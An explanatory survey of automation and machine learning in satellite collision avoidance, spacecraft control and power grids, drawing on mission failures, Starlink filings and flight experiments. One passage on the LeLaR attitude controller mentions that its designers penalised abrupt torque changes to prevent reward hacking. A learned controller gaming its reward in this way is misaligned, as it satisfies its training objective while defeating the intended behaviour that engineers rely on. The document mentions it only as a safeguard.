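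In one test event, the true collision probability was 1.23 × 10⁻⁴ and the network predicted 1.95 × 10⁻⁵. Tok and colleagues call this a slight underestimate within the same risk regime, but the common 10⁻⁴ threshold lies between the two values, so an operator relying on the prediction might not have planned a manoeuvre.

Other researchers have moved from predicting risk to deciding how to respond. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* presents a learned policy that aims to save fuel through earlier manoeuvres, and tests it on historical conjunction messages. It also notes that Pc is often unreliable because observations are scarce. An overconfident covariance would make inaction look less risky than it is, so a controller that weighs fuel against calculated risk could follow its objective exactly and still leave the satellite in danger.

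### Starlink's automated manoeuvres

The largest operational example is Starlink. SpaceX reported to the FCC in July 2026 that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total is 207,152, or about 1,140 a day.

| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
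| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The two earliest figures come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), and Alta Grove reported the third from SpaceX's previous filing.

A Starlink satellite manoeuvres when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds 3 × 10⁻⁷, or three in ten million, so the manoeuvre totals are not counts of near-collisions. SpaceX also applies criteria for miss distance. The company gives the industry standard as 10⁻⁴, more than 300 times higher. A lower threshold produces more manoeuvres in the same traffic, and the fleet has also grown. The ten objects that Starlink satellites manoeuvred to avoid most often were all other operators' satellites, and one of them accounted for 1,809 manoeuvres.

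SpaceX describes an onboard collision avoidance system whose decision rule is a numerical threshold, and its account mentions no learned component. It is not documented whether a learned model helps produce the positions or covariances that feed this rule. Starlink is good evidence that automation can handle collision avoidance at this scale, but its record is not evidence for or against machine learning.

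SpaceX also lists 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce the collision risk as intended. It attributes 19 to late or unreliable predictions for the other object. Twelve of these involved inconsistent radar tracking, five involved newly launched satellites that had not yet been properly screened, and two involved satellites that could manoeuvre but whose operators supplied either inaccurate trajectory data or none. In the remaining three events, an outage at Space-Track.org, the US service that distributes conjunction messages, delayed a warning until it was too late to move. SpaceX does not blame its own avoidance software for any of the 22. Better onboard software would have helped little if the necessary data were missing or wrong.

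### From a threshold to permission to move

At ESA, when the collision probability is near or above the reaction threshold, the debris office alerts the control team, and specialists discuss a possible manoeuvre a few days before the approach. At Starlink, crossing the threshold normally leads to a manoeuvre.

*A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) argues that a system of this second kind turns a measurement into an order. Two conjunctions with the same collision probability may call for different responses if one involves old data, a crewed spacecraft or a second satellite that can also manoeuvre. Oktenli would separate the estimate of risk from the choice of action, and both from the authority to carry it out. Operators could authorise small, reversible corrections in advance, while larger ones would need stronger evidence or human approval. The machine's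 authority would also shrink as its data get older or its models disagree.

This last proposal would help most when the system can detect that its information is poor. It would help less with an overconfident model, which reports bad data as high-quality. An operator would need to check the covariance independently, for example by comparing past predictions with later observations.

Limiting a machine's authority also carries risks. Oktenli accepts that requiring a person to approve every small correction could be dangerous at this scale, since a late decision may leave a satellite on a collision course. Operators defend automation on the same grounds. SpaceX argues that its standing agreements let both parties operate safely without contacting each other before every move. ESA's practice of calling in several teams would be hard to repeat more than a thousand times a day, and such a queue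 would also lower the quality of human review.

### Accumulated risk

Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, worries that the risk adds up even if each manoeuvre succeeds. He puts the risk remaining after a manoeuvre at about one in a million, according to ERR Novaator's *Starlinki tehiskaaslased peavad pea iga nädal ohtude eest põiklema*, an Estonian report on his comments to Space.com. SpaceX plans a fleet of up to 100,000 satellites, which could require more than a million manoeuvres a year by the end of the decade.

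If each of N manoeuvres leaves an independent collision risk p, the chance of at least one collision is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − exp(−Np)

The manoeuvres in SpaceX's last two reports total 355,848 in a year. The table compares this total with a future rate of one million a year. The two lower values of p are assumptions added for comparison.

| Risk left after each manoeuvre | 355,848 manoeuvres | 1 million manoeuvres |
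|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 30% | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million | 10% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4% | 1% |

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on p. Lewis's figure of one in a million is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's threshold of three in ten million, because a satellite at that calculated risk would still need to manoeuvre. If the system works as described, the calculated risk after a manoeuvre should normally be below the threshold, perhaps far below. The true risk could still be higher if the covariances understate the uncertainty in the objects' positions. The calculation also leaves out approaches that never reach the threshold, satellites that cannot move, and debris too small to track. On the other hand, several manoeuvres may involve the same pair of objects, in which case their risks are not independent.

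Raising the threshold would reduce N but increase the risk that the fleet accepts without acting. Lowering it has the opposite effect and uses more fuel. ERR Novaator reports that changes in atmospheric drag make it hard to separate real danger from statistical noise, so satellites burn fuel avoiding threats that don't exist. Learned models might reduce both missed dangers and false alarms if they improved the density forecast, which would make predicted orbits more accurate.

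### When two fleets react to each other

A manoeuvre that removes one conjunction may create others, and it makes other operators' forecasts out of date until they receive the new trajectory. Two automated fleets could therefore undo each other's avoidance manoeuvres.

Suppose two satellites are due to pass with a vertical separation of 50 m. Each satellite's collision-avoidance system calculates that the risk is too high and commands a 300 m climb. If each system used a forecast made before the other's decision, both satellites will spend fuel and still pass 50 m apart. The lower satellite's operator will calculate a safe separation of 250 m, and the upper satellite's operator 350 m. If new data arrive in time, the systems can try again, but their choices may still match.

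SpaceX tries to keep its system and another operator's from acting at once by dividing responsibility by time. When another operator's satellite crosses Starlink's altitudes, that operator usually has the first chance to move, well before the approach. SpaceX acts closer to the time if the risk remains, which provides a backup if the first system fails. This rule works only if the operators agree on when responsibility passes to SpaceX and the first operator shares its new trajectory promptly.

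Such sharing is far from universal. Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX vice-president in charge of Starlink, asked all operators to publish their satellites' predicted trajectories (Sayers, 2026, *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*). He named organisations in China, Russia, the United States, Europe and Japan that do not. One Chinese network is planned for the same altitudes as Starlink, according to ERR Novaator. Lewis would prefer to keep large fleets at separate altitudes, but he concedes that commercial incentives make this difficult.

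A model trained on another fleet's past manoeuvres might predict new ones well until that fleet updated its software, a problem that fixed rules avoid. This distribution shift would have no physical cause and could affect thousands of satellites overnight. If both fleets used learned policies, each retraining could make the other's model less accurate. No operator has reported such a failure, and a published rule about who moves first would prevent much of the problem.

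### How soon a collision could follow

Avoidance systems hide how crowded the orbits have become. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, tried to measure the underlying danger with the CRASH Clock, the expected time to a possible collision if every satellite stopped manoeuvring. The calculation treats orbiting objects rather like molecules in a gas. For one type of object in a thin shell around the Earth, the collision rate is

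Γ = ½ × n² × A × v × V

where n is the number of objects per unit volume, A is the target area that counts as a collision, v is their typical relative speed and V is the shell's volume. Because the rate depends on n², doubling the number of satellites in a shell roughly quadruples it.

Thiele and colleagues estimate the collision rate near 550 km, where Starlink satellites are densest, using a density of 2 × 10⁻⁷ satellites per cubic kilometre, a collision area of 300 square metres, a speed of 10 km/s and a shell 30 km thick. These values give about 0.09 collisions a day, or one every 11 days on average. Including all low orbits, debris and old rocket stages shortens the average to 5.5 days for June 2025, compared with 164 days for January 2018. The researchers later put the average at 2.5 days for May 2026, in an article that Universe Monitor republished as *A new CRASH Clock measures the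 chance of satellite collisions*.

These are averages, so a collision could happen within hours or take weeks. If collisions occur at random at the stated rates, the chance of at least one in the first 24 hours was about 0.6% in 2018, 17% in June 2025 and 33% in May 2026.

The absolute figures depend on what counts as a collision. Thiele and colleagues count any pass within 10 m, though they acknowledge that satellites this close would not always hit. They defend the distance because many satellites have long solar panels and would turn unpredictably without control. They also discuss using 4.8 m, based on average satellite sizes, which would cut the target area to about a quarter and lengthen the June 2025 estimate to roughly 23 days. Coverage from before the paper was revised, such as Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another*, gave a figure of less than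 three days. According to TechSpot's *The "Crash Clock" shows how close we are*, the researchers said criticism from outside experts had improved the analysis. The fall since 2018 is better established than any single value, because the same assumptions apply to each date.

Another objection is that a fault in one company's software would leave other fleets able to avoid its satellites, as long as tracking still worked. A large solar storm is a more plausible cause of a general loss of control, and Thiele considers it the most likely one. It could disable satellites while changing atmospheric drag so much that nobody could predict where objects would be.

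### Debris cascades

In a debris cascade, often called Kessler syndrome, collisions create fragments faster than atmospheric drag removes them, and those fragments cause further collisions. The CRASH Clock measures the time to a first collision, not to a cascade. Thiele and colleagues write that even a runaway cascade would begin slowly and take decades to centuries to develop. The trade site New Space Economy also calls media accounts of an imminent catastrophe misleading, but accepts that debris is a serious problem.

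The best-known accidental collision supports the view that a cascade would develop slowly. In 2009, the working satellite Iridium 33 hit Kosmos 2251, a defunct Russian satellite. FOD News' *TIME Investigation* reports that the collision produced more than 1,800 trackable pieces and notes that no cascade followed, although orbits were far less crowded then. Debris also stays in orbit longer at higher altitudes. Some debris from that collision, near 800 km, will outlast the satellites now in service, while fragments from a collision near 550 km would mostly come down within several years.

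The danger remains at low altitude, however. Universe Monitor's article cites an analysis by Lewis and Donald Kessler, after whom the syndrome is named, which found that below 800 km, only the crowded band near 550 km exceeds the threshold for a runaway. The threshold describes where a population would tend over a long time if conditions stayed the same, so the band could still be used for decades.

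Debris can also come from a satellite that breaks up on its own. FOD News' *New Peer-Reviewed Study Puts CRASH Clock LEO Collision Risk at 2.5 Days* reports that Starlink 34343 fragmented in March 2026 and released dozens of pieces. SpaceX lists a suspected hardware failure as the cause of the satellite's loss.

Thiele told TechSpot that a major collision at 550 km would not make the orbit permanently unusable but would require many more avoidance manoeuvres. The first days would be the hardest for automated systems. Radars need time to find new fragments and measure their orbits, so early covariances would be large and many Pc values would be diluted. A learned risk model would also have to assess fragments unlike most objects in its training data while the number of decisions was rising.

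## Automated control aboard spacecraft

Satellite operators usually have hours or days to plan for a predicted collision, but a failing sensor or a landing on Mars may leave only seconds. In those cases, the spacecraft often has to respond before anyone on Earth knows something has happened.

### Why spacecraft act alone

Distance is one reason spacecraft use automated control. Mars is about 225 million km away on average, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to reach Earth. A driver on Earth who sees a rover heading into soft sand is looking at images about 12.5 minutes old, and a command to stop will take another 12.5 minutes to arrive.

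Satellites in low orbit have almost no signal delay, but a ground station can reach them only while they are above its horizon. For InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German research satellite about 520 km up, each pass lasts at most about 12 minutes (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *LeLaR*). Each orbit takes about an hour and a half, so a fault that begins just after a pass can go unnoticed for a long time.

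Power and computing capacity are also scarce. InnoCube's operators limited each unsupervised control experiment to 15 minutes, partly to save power. The satellite's attitude computer runs at 40 MHz with 256 kB of memory, and a learned controller must fit within what the other software leaves free.

### Fault protection and its limits

The usual safeguard is fault protection, onboard software that normally follows written rules to detect a fault, isolate its source and reconfigure the spacecraft to work around it. Suppose a satellite has three gyroscopes that measure the same rotation. The software detects a fault when their readings differ by more than a set limit. If two agree, it isolates the third as the likely source, then stops using that gyroscope or switches on a spare. If the readings still make no sense, the satellite turns off nonessential equipment and enters safe mode, facing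 the Sun until engineers respond.

Safe mode is most reliable when the spacecraft has to do little. InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and collects more power than it uses even while tumbling, so in safe mode its control software can stop sending commands. Lunar Trailblazer had to find the Sun and turn its panels toward it, but a sign error in its software turned them away.

During some manoeuvres, stopping is dangerous. A lander that shuts down its engines halfway to the ground will crash, and a spacecraft about to dock may drift into its target. A probe arriving at a planet has to brake at the right moment or it will fly past. In December 2010, software aboard the Japanese probe Akatsuki detected an abnormal attitude partway through the braking burn at Venus and shut the engine down. The probe missed Venus and took five years to return to the planet. Engineers can program a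 spacecraft to continue through minor faults at such times, but it may then act on bad data.

### Three failures of conventional automation

DART, Hitomi and Schiaparelli all failed under conventional, rule-based automation with no learned components. The failures are relevant here because in each case a wrong estimate triggered an automatic response that would have been reasonable if the estimate had been right.

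NASA launched DART on 15 April 2005 to approach and manoeuvre around MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* reports that DART met all its objectives for the first eight hours, although ground staff noticed anomalies in its navigation. The onboard software compared its own estimate of DART's position and speed with GPS measurements, and reset the estimate to the measurements whenever the two differed too much. The measured speed was slightly wrong, so the error kept returning and the thrusters kept firing in response.

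DART ran out of thruster fuel during the approach and could not avoid a slow collision with MUBLCOM, according to SpaceDaily's *Lots Of Little Errors Caused DART Spacecraft Mishap* (2006). Its collision-avoidance software was little help because it relied on the same navigation data. Operators could not intervene after launch because DART had no means of receiving commands. SpaceNews reports that the $110 million mission ended in less than 11 hours instead of the planned 24. Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, said that there was no single cause and that avoiding any one of several errors would have prevented the failure.

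Hitomi, a 2,700 kg X-ray observatory, failed more slowly. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency JAXA, traces the loss to a correction that the attitude software applied to gyroscope readings. On 26 March 2016 this correction settled at a wrong value, and the software calculated that the satellite was rotating at about 22 degrees an hour when it was still. To cancel the supposed rotation, the software changed the speed of the reaction wheels, motor-driven wheels that turn a spacecraft in the opposite direction, and this set the satellite turning. A star tracker, which measures attitude from the positions of stars, could have exposed the mistake, but the software rejected its readings because they differed too much from the gyroscope estimate. The Register's *Jaxa's litany of errors spun Hitomi to pieces* (2016) reports that mission controllers started the wheels,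 whereas JAXA describes an automatic response.

Eventually one of Hitomi's wheels reached its limit, which triggered a "safe hold" mode. SpaceNews reports that thrusters should then have stopped the spin, but an incorrect control parameter caused them to speed it up. The solar arrays and optical bench tore off. Controllers had updated the parameter after the satellite extended an instrument boom. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory* attributes the failure to a lack of operating procedures for making such a major change.

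About six hours passed between the first false reading and the break-up. Controllers could in principle have intervened, but only during brief contacts and only if they recognised the problem. Once the arrays had broken off, no command could recover the satellite. Mission control last heard from it on 28 March, less than six weeks into a planned three-year mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*.

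On 19 October 2016, the European test lander Schiaparelli descended through the Martian atmosphere in about six minutes. Its signals took nearly ten minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not intervene. ESA's inquiry, published in 2017, found that the lander swung faster than expected when its parachute opened. A sensor that measured its rotation reached its maximum reading and stayed there about a second longer than engineers had allowed for. The navigation software added up this false rotation and calculated an orientation about 165 degrees wrong, as if the lander were almost upside down.

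The error became dangerous when the lander began using radar to measure its distance from the ground. To convert a slanted distance, r, into an altitude, h, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated tilt, θ:

h = r × cos θ

For a radar distance of 3.7 km and a tilt of 165 degrees, h is −3.6 km, which is below the surface. The software responded as if the lander had nearly finished its descent. It released the parachute, fired the braking engines for three seconds instead of about thirty, and switched on equipment meant for use on the ground. The lander was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit the surface at about 540 km/h. Nobody on Earth could have intervened during the descent, because the lander crashed before its first signals from the atmosphere reached Earth.

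Readable rules did not prevent these failures, but they helped investigators trace a wrong number from the sensor to the command. A neural network that estimated altitude could make an equally harmful mistake and would probably be harder to diagnose. The cases also show that a backup can fail along with the system it protects. DART's backup used the same bad data, and Hitomi's contained an error of its own. A check that rejected negative altitudes could have caught Schiaparelli's mistake and would work equally well on a learned model's output.

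### Learned systems in flight

Four experiments in 2025 gave learned components different amounts of control. The one on the Mars rover Perseverance had the most human checking. The rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December along routes planned by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that can also interpret images. The model, running on Earth, analysed orbital images and slope data, then wrote waypoints in the rover's command language. Engineers at JPL ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars.

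JPL's announcement describes a route made without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that rover drivers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one place, ground-level images that the model had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. Older navigation software aboard the rover also steered around obstacles between waypoints. These checks matter because a rover can usually stop safely but can't always start moving again. Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Two successful drives show that the process can work, but they are far too few to estimate how often the model would choose a dangerous route.

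*Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a test on 13 February 2025 with Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm wide that uses fans to fly around the station's cabin. A neural network proposed a path, and a conventional optimiser then improved it while enforcing limits on speed, force and distance from virtual obstacles. For comparison, the optimiser also solved each problem starting from a straight-line path.

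| Type of path | Average planning time from a straight line | Average planning time from the network's path |
|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Movement with rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

When obstacles were unfamiliar, the network often proposed a path straight through them, which the optimiser had to repair. The final paths also required about 12% more control effort on average, as the optimiser measured it, than those it found when starting from a straight line. Distribution shift therefore made planning slower and somewhat less efficient, but the network's mistakes did not go directly to the fans. There would be less protection against those mistakes if the robot had to move before the optimiser finished.

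The US Naval Research Laboratory removed that intermediate step. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 27 May 2025 in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning directly set the forces and torques that moved an Astrobee robot. In about seven minutes the robot undocked, turned, moved half a metre and tried twice to dock.

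The first docking attempt failed when the position error exceeded a preset limit and the software automatically switched to the robot's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded while the communications link was down. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure but suspect a fault in the robot's estimate of its own position. If they are right, the standard controller relied on the same faulty estimate, and the switch may have worked mainly because holding still is easier than docking.

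The learned controller was also less accurate than the standard one, although the comparison in orbit used a simulation of the standard controller. Chapin and colleagues propose that learned controllers could be more robust, because engineers can train them on hundreds of thousands of simulations with varied conditions. They also expect new behaviours to take minutes to hours to develop, but acknowledge that engineers can't yet verify learned controllers as formally as conventional ones.

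Djebko and colleagues trained the University of Würzburg's LeLaR attitude controller entirely in simulation and first ran it aboard the InnoCube satellite on 30 October 2025. They call this the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. Once a second, the controller read the satellite's estimated attitude, rotation and wheel speeds, among other data, and set the torque of three reaction wheels. The satellite came within 1 degree of its target attitude on every axis after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining four and a half minutes.

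Written rules kept the controller within narrow limits. The wheels can reach 16,400 revolutions per minute, but the team capped them at 1,000 on two axes and 500 on the third, later raising the caps to 1,500 and 700. A separate module called the Safety Cage would have switched the controller off if the satellite had rotated faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, but it never triggered. The team also retrained the network with a penalty for fast rotation and, to prevent reward hacking, another for abrupt changes in torque.

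On 17 December the retrained controller completed seven manoeuvres in a row, all to within 1 degree. InnoCube's conventional controller achieved that accuracy in only three of seven. However, its designers had needed only 17-degree accuracy and had not tuned it after launch, so the comparison is weak evidence that learned control is better.

The 1-degree result also depends on the gyroscopes, because the team used them both to steer the satellite and to measure how well it pointed. An uncorrected gyroscope error of 0.02 degrees per second, about the spread the team assumed for one axis in training, would turn the satellite by 1.2 degrees a minute without showing up in the results. Hitomi's false rotation was smaller, at about 0.006 degrees per second. InnoCube could tolerate such an error because it does not need to face the Sun, and Djebko and colleagues claim to have tested only relative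 pointing.

### What is different about neural networks in orbit

A network trained in a simulator may learn to depend on details that are wrong in orbit. The InnoCube team prepared its controller for some differences by varying the simulated satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15%, but did not simulate the problems that the reaction wheels had in orbit. The wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to start, ignored commands at low speeds, or reported sudden changes in speed that had not happened. The controller still reached its targets, but in orbit the seven manoeuvres took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 in simulation. Conventional systems have the same problem, as Schiaparelli's parachute showed, but engineers can often work out what a simple control formula will do outside the conditions they tested.

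Radiation can also cause errors, because a charged particle can flip a stored bit. None of the flight experiments above has a published count of such errors, but engineers have measured them in ordinary spacecraft memory. JPL usually counted about 280 single-bit errors a day on Cassini, a Saturn probe with two 2.5-gigabit data recorders. That rate is on the order of one error per ten million bits per day. On one day during a solar storm in November 1997, JPL counted more than four times as many.

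LeLaR's network takes up about 105 kB, or 840,000 bits. At Cassini's rate, it would have an error about once every 12 days, and the chance of one during a 15-minute experiment would be slightly under 1 in 1,000. The real figure could be much higher or lower because InnoCube has different memory chips and a different orbit.

The effect of an error depends on which bit flips. Networks commonly store each weight, a number that sets how strongly one value influences another, in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the remaining digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The network's output would still have the form of a torque command, and InnoCube's limits would cap the torque, but the controller could keep commanding the maximum in the wrong direction until the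 Safety Cage stopped it.

An error in a stored weight lasts until someone reloads the network, whereas an error in an intermediate result usually disappears at the next calculation. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, and a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, can reveal that a weight has changed. Both methods also work for conventional software, but a simple conventional controller has so few settings that engineers can also set a sensible range for each one. They can't easily do this for thousands of weights with no individual meaning.

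Engineers often use fewer bits per weight to save memory and power, which also limits the damage from a flipped bit. With 8-bit weights in steps of 1/128, a single error can turn 0.5 into −0.5 but can't produce an enormous number. But rounding can shift every weight by up to 0.004, which may change a close decision, so engineers need to test the reduced network itself rather than rely on results from the original. LeLaR flew an uncompressed network, so its results don't show how this kind of rounding affects performance.

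Operators can replace a faulty neural network by radio, but nobody can repair the satellite by hand if the replacement stops it from communicating. InnoCube can store several networks and load any of them on command, and it still has its conventional controller. SateLight, described by Li and colleagues and tested on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2, sends only the changed parts of an application and can restore the previous version. It shortened transmission time by 57% on average, and all the updates installed correctly. A correctly installed model can still behave badly, and restoring the old version works only if the satellite can still receive the command or is programmed to restore it automatically.

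InnoCube's operators cancelled a software update that would have run two attitude computers at once, because they considered it too risky. This left the satellite with one set of magnetic actuators to counter its own magnetism, although the simulator had modelled two. The controller still worked because its training had included errors large enough to cover the difference.

### Losses attributed to learned components

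No public investigation appears to have attributed the loss of a spacecraft to a learned component. This is only weak evidence of safety, because learned controllers have had direct command for minutes at a time, within tight limits and usually with a conventional controller available. Private operators also seldom publish full investigations of their losses, so outsiders may not know whether a failed satellite used a learned component. The closest published case among these experiments is Astrobee's failed docking, which caused no damage and still has no confirmed cause.

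## Power grids, water supply and nuclear plants

An electricity grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so power stations have to match demand second by second. A shortfall shows up first in the frequency of the alternating current. European grids run at 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz), and their large generators turn in step with one another. When supply suddenly drops, the generators' heavy rotors provide the missing energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency.

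The speed of the fall depends on the inertia constant, H, which is the energy stored in the rotors divided by the generators' rated power. If H is 4 seconds, the rotors hold enough energy to supply full power for four seconds. When a grid running at frequency f₀ loses a fraction ΔP of its supply, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

The factor of 2 appears because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a rotor that slows by 1% loses about 2% of its energy. For a 5% loss on a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 s, the frequency falls at about 0.31 Hz per second. It would fall by 1 Hz in about three seconds if nothing responded. Solar panels have no rotors, and if they replaced enough generators to halve H, the same fall would take about 1.6 seconds.

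Automatic equipment therefore responds first. Power stations raise their output and batteries discharge. If the frequency still falls too far, relays carry out load shedding. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes this as taking blocks of customers offline to prevent a total collapse. These relays normally compare the frequency with a fixed limit and contain no learned component.

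### How one failure becomes a blackout

Grid operators also plan for the sudden loss of any one important generator or line, under a rule called the N-1 criterion. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, together carry 180 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and the grid keeps working. If a second fails, the last line has to carry all 180 MW. It heats up and sags, perhaps into a tree, and protective equipment disconnects it.

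The operator can prevent this by cutting the total flow to 100 MW after the first failure, so that either remaining line could carry it alone. The N-1 criterion thus protects a grid against a series of failures only if operators notice each one and adjust in time.

Soon after 2 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working without giving any sign that it had stopped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, operators took no action because they did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees.

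A second safeguard, the regional grid operator's state estimator, failed for much of that afternoon. This program combines imperfect measurements into a consistent picture of flows and voltages, but it lacked correct information about a line that was out of service and gave no valid results. Soon after 4 p.m. another major line in Ohio, Sammis-Star, disconnected, and within minutes the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power.

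*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which then coordinated reliability standards in North America, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, including poor tree-trimming. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but the alarm failure still matters to control-room designers because a screen with no alarms looked the same whether the grid was healthy or the software had stopped. The alarm system and the state estimator were both conventional software.

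The operators in Ohio had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the loss of Sammis-Star. In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the last link to France was lost 27 seconds after the first large loss of generation. The table combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
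|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and frequency oscillate in two episodes. Operators damp them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises voltages |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise again as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
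| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, the last link, disconnects |

The three large disconnections totalled 2,010 MW. EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, reported in an early analysis that the grid had enough reserves for a loss of 2,000 MW. The loss was therefore close to what operators had planned for, but excessive voltage was spreading the failure.

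Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output absorbed only 10 at half output, even if the voltage was already too high. A plant that disconnected absorbed none, so each disconnection raised the voltage and pushed other plants towards their own limits.

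Spain's rules also left little margin for error. They allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440. Some generators were set to disconnect earlier than the rules allowed.

Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had planned for falling frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage because it leaves lines more lightly loaded. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have prevented the collapse either.

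Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have helped, but Spanish operators switched them by hand. Only about 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends automatic switching, which could follow a written rule, such as connecting a reactor when voltage passes a limit.

No investigation has traced either blackout to a learned component. The Iberian blackout is still a reason for caution about learned controllers, because it was the first in Europe driven by overvoltage. A model trained on the European grid's earlier blackouts would have had no example of such a collapse.

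### Forecasts, approximations and language models

Forecasting is probably the best-established use of machine learning on grids. Operators use forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine to decide which power stations to run and how much reserve to keep. But a model can learn only from what the grid's meters record, and many meters record a household's demand minus its solar output, so demand appears to rise when panels disconnect. In the minute before the Iberian collapse, the net load of local networks rose by roughly 317 MW, partly because rooftop panels had tripped. A model given only the net load could not distinguish this from customers using more electricity.

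Machine learning can also speed up power-flow calculations, which work out the voltage at each substation and the flow on each line. A conventional program starts with a guess and corrects it until the equations balance. Operators may need thousands of these calculations, for example to study line failures. A grid with 186 lines has 186 ways to lose one line and 17,205 ways to lose two. A neural network trained on solved cases can estimate each result in one pass.

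The safest way to use such a network is to pick out the cases that need an exact calculation. Suppose its estimates are always within 2 percentage points of the true loading. An engineer who sends every case with an estimated loading above 95% to the conventional program will catch every overload, because a line at 100% of its limit will have an estimate of at least 98%. But the 2-point bound comes from test cases and may not hold for an unusual arrangement of the grid. If the model estimates 90% for an overloaded line, the engineer won't run the exact calculation and will miss the overload.

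Language models have a less direct role. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of a tool that reads reports of planned equipment outages. Such a tool could save time, but a wrong summary might lead a dispatcher to think a line will be available when it won't be. CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers. Two dispatchers could therefore plan for the same evening using different information.

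### Learning to switch the network

Machine-learning researchers have given particular attention to topology control, which means changing how the grid's parts are connected. A substation often has two busbars, metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect. Moving a line from one bar to the other changes the path of the current and can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere. The alternative is redispatch, in which the operator pays power stations to change their output.

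The difficulty is the number of choices. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a set of test problems designed with grid operators, give the number of useful arrangements of a two-bar substation as

N = 2^(L + G + D − 1) − 2^(G + D) − 1

where L is the number of lines, G the number of generators and D the number of customer connections, or loads. With four lines, two generators and one load, N is 64 − 8 − 1 = 55. Each additional line roughly doubles the total, and one large substation can have more than 65,000 arrangements. Operators now choose by hand, based largely on past practice, because no method can find the best arrangement on a large grid in reasonable time.

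RTE, the French transmission operator, set up the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions to test whether software could do better. Competitors submit an agent that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A run ends early if the grid collapses, for example because it can no longer meet demand or has split into separate parts. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) lists the winners.

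| Year | Main challenge | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A small grid with 14 substations | Reinforcement learning that began by imitating good decisions |
| 2020 (robustness track) | An opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines | Search through a limited set of actions, trained by an evolutionary method |
| 2021 | Trust: agents could ask a human operator for help | A combination based on the 2020 method |
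| 2022 | 118 substations, with more renewable power and storage | Tree search guided by a neural network |
| 2023 | A new version of the 2022 challenge | Reinforcement learning with handwritten rules |

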